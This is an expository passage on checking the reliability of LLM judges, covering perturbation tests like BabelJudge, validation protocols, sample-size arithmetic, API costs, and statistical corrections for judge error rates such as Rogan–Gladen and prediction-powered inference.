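Shreyas KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, built a test that needs no human labels. It takes a good reference answer and damages a copy of it, so the original should be the better of the two. There are five kinds of damage: cutting the last sentences, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, removing names, and padding the answer with repeated sentences. Padding makes the worse answer longer, which exposes a judge that prefers length. The judge compares each original with its damaged copy in both orders, and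 the reliability score is

*R* = (0.6*a* + 0.4*c*) × (1 − 0.8|Δ|) × (1 − 0.7 max(0, 2*v* − 1)).

Here *a* is accuracy over both orders and *c* is order consistency. Δ is how much more often the original wins when it comes first than when it comes second. If there are no ties, Δ is twice the position bias. *v* is the share of verdicts on padded pairs that favour the padded copy.

KC tested a compressed version of Qwen 2.5 7B in four languages:

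| Language | Accuracy | Order consistency | Δ | Padded copy preferred | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.815 | 0.630 | +0.070 | 0.075 | 0.700 |
| Hindi | 0.835 | 0.670 | +0.090 | 0.250 | 0.714 |
| Arabic | 0.770 | 0.640 | −0.040 | 0.175 | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 0.660 | 0.480 | −0.080 | 0.175 | 0.550 |

For Swahili, the first bracket is 0.6 × 0.660 + 0.4 × 0.480 = 0.588. The position penalty multiplies this by 1 − 0.8 × 0.080 = 0.936, and the length penalty is zero, so *R* is 0.550. Of the four languages, only Swahili falls below 0.65, the minimum KC proposes for using a judge.

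The paper's text overstates the gap between *R* and accuracy. It gives the average *R* as 0.614, or 15.6 points below average accuracy, but the four values in the table average 0.665, or 10.5 points below. The text also puts Swahili 23 points behind Hindi on *R*, but the gap in the table is 16.4 points. The gap in accuracy is larger, at 17.5 points, so accuracy alone would have revealed the problem with Swahili.

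The score also doesn't show how often the judge is right when it chooses the same answer in both orders. If the judge declared no ties, it was always right on such pairs in English and Hindi. Its order consistency there was the lowest possible for its accuracy *a* (2*a* − 1), so all its errors came from verdicts that changed with the order. In Swahili, it was right on only about 83% of such pairs. A developer could therefore run this judge in both orders in English and send the contradictory verdicts to a person, but the same plan would let many errors through in Swahili.

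KC chose the weights and the 0.65 threshold by judgment, and some poor judges can pass. For example, a judge that is right on 42% of the pairs scores 0.6 × 0.42 + 0.4 = 0.652 if it never changes its verdict when the order is swapped and has no length penalty. The length penalty starts only when the judge prefers the padded copy more than half the time, so it never applied in this study. A judge that consistently chose the padded copy on half of the pairs containing one, and was right on all the other pairs, would score 0.94.

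The sample is also small, since each language had only ten reference answers, which produced 100 pairs and 200 calls. Even if the pairs were independent, the English score would have a margin of error of about ±0.06, so it isn't clearly above 0.65. Some edits may also fail to damage the answer. Changing numbers has no effect on an answer that contains none, and Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters to help identify names. A tester should remove pairs in which the two answers are identical, because their gold labels are meaningless.

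The damage method is still an easy way to find obvious failures in a language where a developer has good answers but no labelled pairs. It is less informative about close comparisons, because KC deliberately made the damage easy to see.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) combines measures of how sensitive a judge's scores are to different influences, such as answer formatting, by taking either the largest sensitivity or the root mean square. For sensitivities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, the largest is 0.6 and the root mean square 0.36, so the largest is the safer choice for a pass mark. The method then pulls all scores towards a central value and adds random noise, to limit how often these influences can move the scores by more than a chosen amount. The guarantee covers only the batch of answers and the kinds of change tested.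 Pulling the scores together also shrinks the real differences between answers, so a small remaining bias can still decide a close ranking.

### Separate requirements

Norman and colleagues propose a five-step protocol for checking a judge before use:

| Step | Failure it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Report kappa or alpha beside exact match, as the main figure | Agreement that is mostly chance | A bias that happens to match the gold labels |
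| Judge each pair in both orders and report position bias | A lean towards one position | Flips in opposite directions that cancel out |
| Repeat the test at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off | Verdicts that change between calls | Errors that repeat every time |
| Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preference and one on correctness | A judge that is good at only one kind of task | Failures in other languages or on the developer's own task |
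| If test–retest reliability exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 | A repeatable judge that follows position | A less repeatable judge with the same bias |

Only the last step has a pass mark. Its two thresholds first appear in a hypothesis about the study's results, and Norman and colleagues don't derive them from the harm a given bias would cause. They don't derive the minimum of three runs or two benchmarks either, and they leave a principled basis for sample sizes to future work. A developer should also drop the condition in the last step and apply the limit to every judge, because a position bias of 0.19 is no more acceptable in a judge whose reliability is 0.90.

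The test would have fewer gaps if it also reported the order flip rate, which includes the flips that cancel out in position bias, and checked for length bias. Norman and colleagues recommend giving length bias less attention because the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But that correlation could miss a preference for length if the shorter answers in the test tended to be better. Comparing answers with padded copies is a more direct test because the longer answer is known to be worse.

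Louis Yiven Zhu proposes four lines to include in any report on a judge that marks answers against a checklist:

- **The test set.** Next to any reliability figure, give the number of checklist points, answers and questions, the spread of the gold scores, and the average correlation between points. This helps readers spot a coefficient that is low only because the answers were similar.
- **The same coefficient on gold labels.** This shows whether a low value comes from the test set.
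- **The right name for the dependability index.** This stops readers from comparing it with an accuracy.
- **Error rates.** Give the share of absent points that the judge accepts and the share of present points that it rejects, overall and for each checklist line. This catches a judge that is too lenient or too strict.

Only the error rates describe the judge directly, and none of the four lines sets a pass mark. Zhu's example shows why a report should count unusable outputs. With a pass mark of five points, Claude Haiku 4.5 made the right decision on 92.8% of the answers with usable verdicts, but on only 79.5% of all 210 answers if unusable outputs count as errors.

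A developer can derive a threshold from the intended use. Suppose a filter will receive about 500 bad answers a day, and the developer can tolerate 25 of them getting through. The false-accept rate must be at most 25/500, or 5%. If a judge will instead be used to choose between two systems, the developer can start from the smallest difference between them that would change the decision.

### How many items each check needs

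Most of these checks measure a proportion, whose standard error is

√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*],

where *p* is the proportion and *n* the number of independent items. An order consistency of 0.90 on 200 pairs has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or about 0.02. The 95% interval runs from about 0.86 to 0.94. This result supports a requirement of 0.85 but not one of 0.90, since a judge whose true consistency is slightly below 0.90 could easily have produced it. Halving the standard error takes four times as many pairs.

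For error rates, *n* is the number of items in the relevant class. A test of 200 answers may contain only ten bad ones. If the judge accepts one of them, the measured false-accept rate is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 40%. To show with 95% confidence that the false-accept rate is below 1%, a judge must reject about 300 bad answers without a mistake.

Items that share a question or a source answer carry less information than independent ones. Zhu's judge graded about 800 absent points and accepted 10.4% of them. The simple formula, which treats the points as independent, gives an interval of about 8% to 13%. But the points came from only 13 questions, and resampling whole questions widened the interval to 5.5%–15.5%. BabelJudge has the same problem, because its 100 pairs per language come from ten reference answers.

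Every added requirement also gives a sound judge another chance to fail by bad luck. If a judge has a 5% chance of failing each of five independent checks, it fails at least one 23% of the time. After a narrow failure, it makes sense to repeat that check on new items.

### What the extra calls cost

An accuracy test on 200 pairs needs 200 calls. Judging every pair three times in each order needs 1,200. Two benchmarks of that size need 2,400, compared with 400 for a single pass over both. Those 2,400 calls give accuracy, kappa, order consistency, position bias and test–retest reliability. Repeating only one of the two orders cuts the total to 1,600 calls and still provides a baseline for the flip rate.

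The calls are usually cheap. If each prompt has 2,000 tokens, 2,400 calls use 4.8 million input tokens. At the April 2026 prices that Norman and colleagues list, that input would cost $24 with Claude Opus 4.6 and about $1 with Qwen 3 8B, and output would be charged on top. Labels are likely to cost more, especially when each language and task needs its own. Repeated calls and order swaps don't need new labels, so there is little reason to skip them.

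### Correcting a result for known errors

A judge doesn't have to be perfect to give a useful pass rate for a whole set of answers. If its error rates are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening can correct the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate − false-accept rate) / (true-accept rate − false-accept rate).

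The argument for balanced accuracy uses a formula that gives the rate a judge will report when the true rate is known. The correction solves that formula for the true rate.

If Zhu's judge marks 60% of checklist points as present, correcting for its acceptance rates (10.4% false accepts and 99.9% true accepts) gives an estimated true share of (0.60 − 0.104)/(0.999 − 0.104), or about 55%. In the study, the judge marked about 59.7% of points as present, and the true share was 55.1%. This match confirms only the arithmetic, because the acceptance rates came from the same answers. The rates also apply to single checklist points, so they can't correct the share of whole answers that pass.

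How much the correction matters depends on the pass rate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge decided whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. It recognised 87.1% of the true matches and wrongly matched 3.2% of the other pairs. With these error rates, an observed match rate of 6% is corrected to 3.3%, but one of 20% stays at 20% because the missed matches and false matches cancel out.

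The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one. If *o* is the observed pass rate, θ the true one, *t* the true-accept rate and *f* the false-accept rate, the squared standard error is about

[*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + θ²*t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₁ + (1 − θ)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀] / (*t* − *f*)²,

where *n* is the number of answers judged, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of good and bad answers with labels. Lee and colleagues use a judge with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3 as an example. With 1,000 judged answers, 100 labelled good ones and 100 labelled bad ones, an observed 60% becomes 50%, give or take ten points.

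They also give a case in which about 200 labels narrow the interval to a width of roughly 0.1. But the observed pass rate there equals the false-accept rate, so the corrected rate is zero, and the interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below zero.

In the 50% example, labelling 200 randomly chosen answers and ignoring the judge would give a margin of about seven points, which is narrower than the corrected result's. Lee and colleagues calculate that if the true pass rate is 50% and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, it must be right at least 85% of the time to be worth using. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena data was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

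### When the correction fails

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the correction needs a judge that accepts good answers more often than bad ones. If the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero. If they are close, a small error in either rate causes a large error in the result.

Having too few labels causes the same trouble. Suppose the judge that accepted one of ten bad answers also accepts 90% of good answers and passes 30% of a new set. If its false-accept rate is 10%, the corrected pass rate is 25%. But the ten labels are compatible with any false-accept rate from 2% to 40%, so the corrected pass rate could be anywhere from 32% to below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) concludes that even 48 labelled items per system are too few for a precise corrected result.

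Shen and colleagues prove that if the assumed error rates are wrong, the estimate stays biased however many unlabelled answers are added. When failures are rare, the false-alarm rate matters most. Suppose 5% of outputs are failures, and a judge flags 90% of the failures and 5% of the acceptable outputs. It will flag 9.25% of all outputs. A developer who assumes a false-alarm rate of 3% instead of 5% will calculate a failure rate of 7.2%. Assuming that the judge catches 88% of failures instead of 90% changes the result only from 5% to 5.1%.

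The correction also can't recover failures the judge never detects. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. The formula gives zero or a negative number when the observed rate is zero.

Shen and colleagues propose estimating the failure rate and both error rates together, while keeping each error rate within a range that the labelled data support. The range narrows as labels are added. This constraint adds a small bias but reduces random variation. On real data, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other recent methods, and by up to about 30% when the team also grouped the answers by the judge's confidence. The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same model.

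### Reusing error rates for another model

Developers can measure a judge's error rates once and apply them to every new model only if the rates stay the same across models. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that they can change even when the judge treats all models alike. Suppose a judge accepts 5% of bad short answers and 25% of bad long ones. Its false-accept rate is 15% for a model whose bad answers are half long and half short, but 23% for one whose bad answers are 90% long.

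The correction magnifies such differences because it divides by the gap between the true-accept and false-accept rates. If that gap is 0.3 and the judge's leniency towards a new model raises the observed pass rate by three points, the corrected rate will be ten points too high.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a comparison in which the judge, Mistral Large, favored the less accurate model. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33.0 points behind. The gap between the judge's true-accept and false-accept rates was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval of −63.5 to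 +52.8 points was too wide to be useful.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, adjusts the human result instead of inverting the judge's errors:

estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on all the other answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled ones).

Suppose people pass 50 of 100 labelled answers, and the judge passes 60 of the same 100 and 63% of 10,000 others. The method adds the difference between the judge's two pass rates, multiplied by a weight λ, to the human pass rate. If λ is 0.8, the estimate is 0.50 + 0.8 × (0.63 − 0.60) = 52.4%. λ depends on how closely the judge follows the human labels, so a useless judge gets almost no weight and the estimate stays close to the human pass rate. On the biology questions, this method correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. The labelled answers must come from the model under test.

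A judge must be fairly good to save much labelling this way. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between the judge's scores and human ones. At that level, 100 human labels are worth about 150.

A judge's error rates can also change between versions of the same system. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared successive versions of coding agents, using software tests as the reference. Correcting the new version's results with the judge's error rates on the old version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Judges also accepted more of the failed solutions from more capable agents, so a judge strict enough for one version could be too lenient for the next.

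Some teams monitor a judge by having it score the same labelled answers at regular intervals. Li points out that this detects changes in the judge but not new mistakes the judge makes on answers from a new version of the model it scores. To detect those, a developer has to label some of the new answers.
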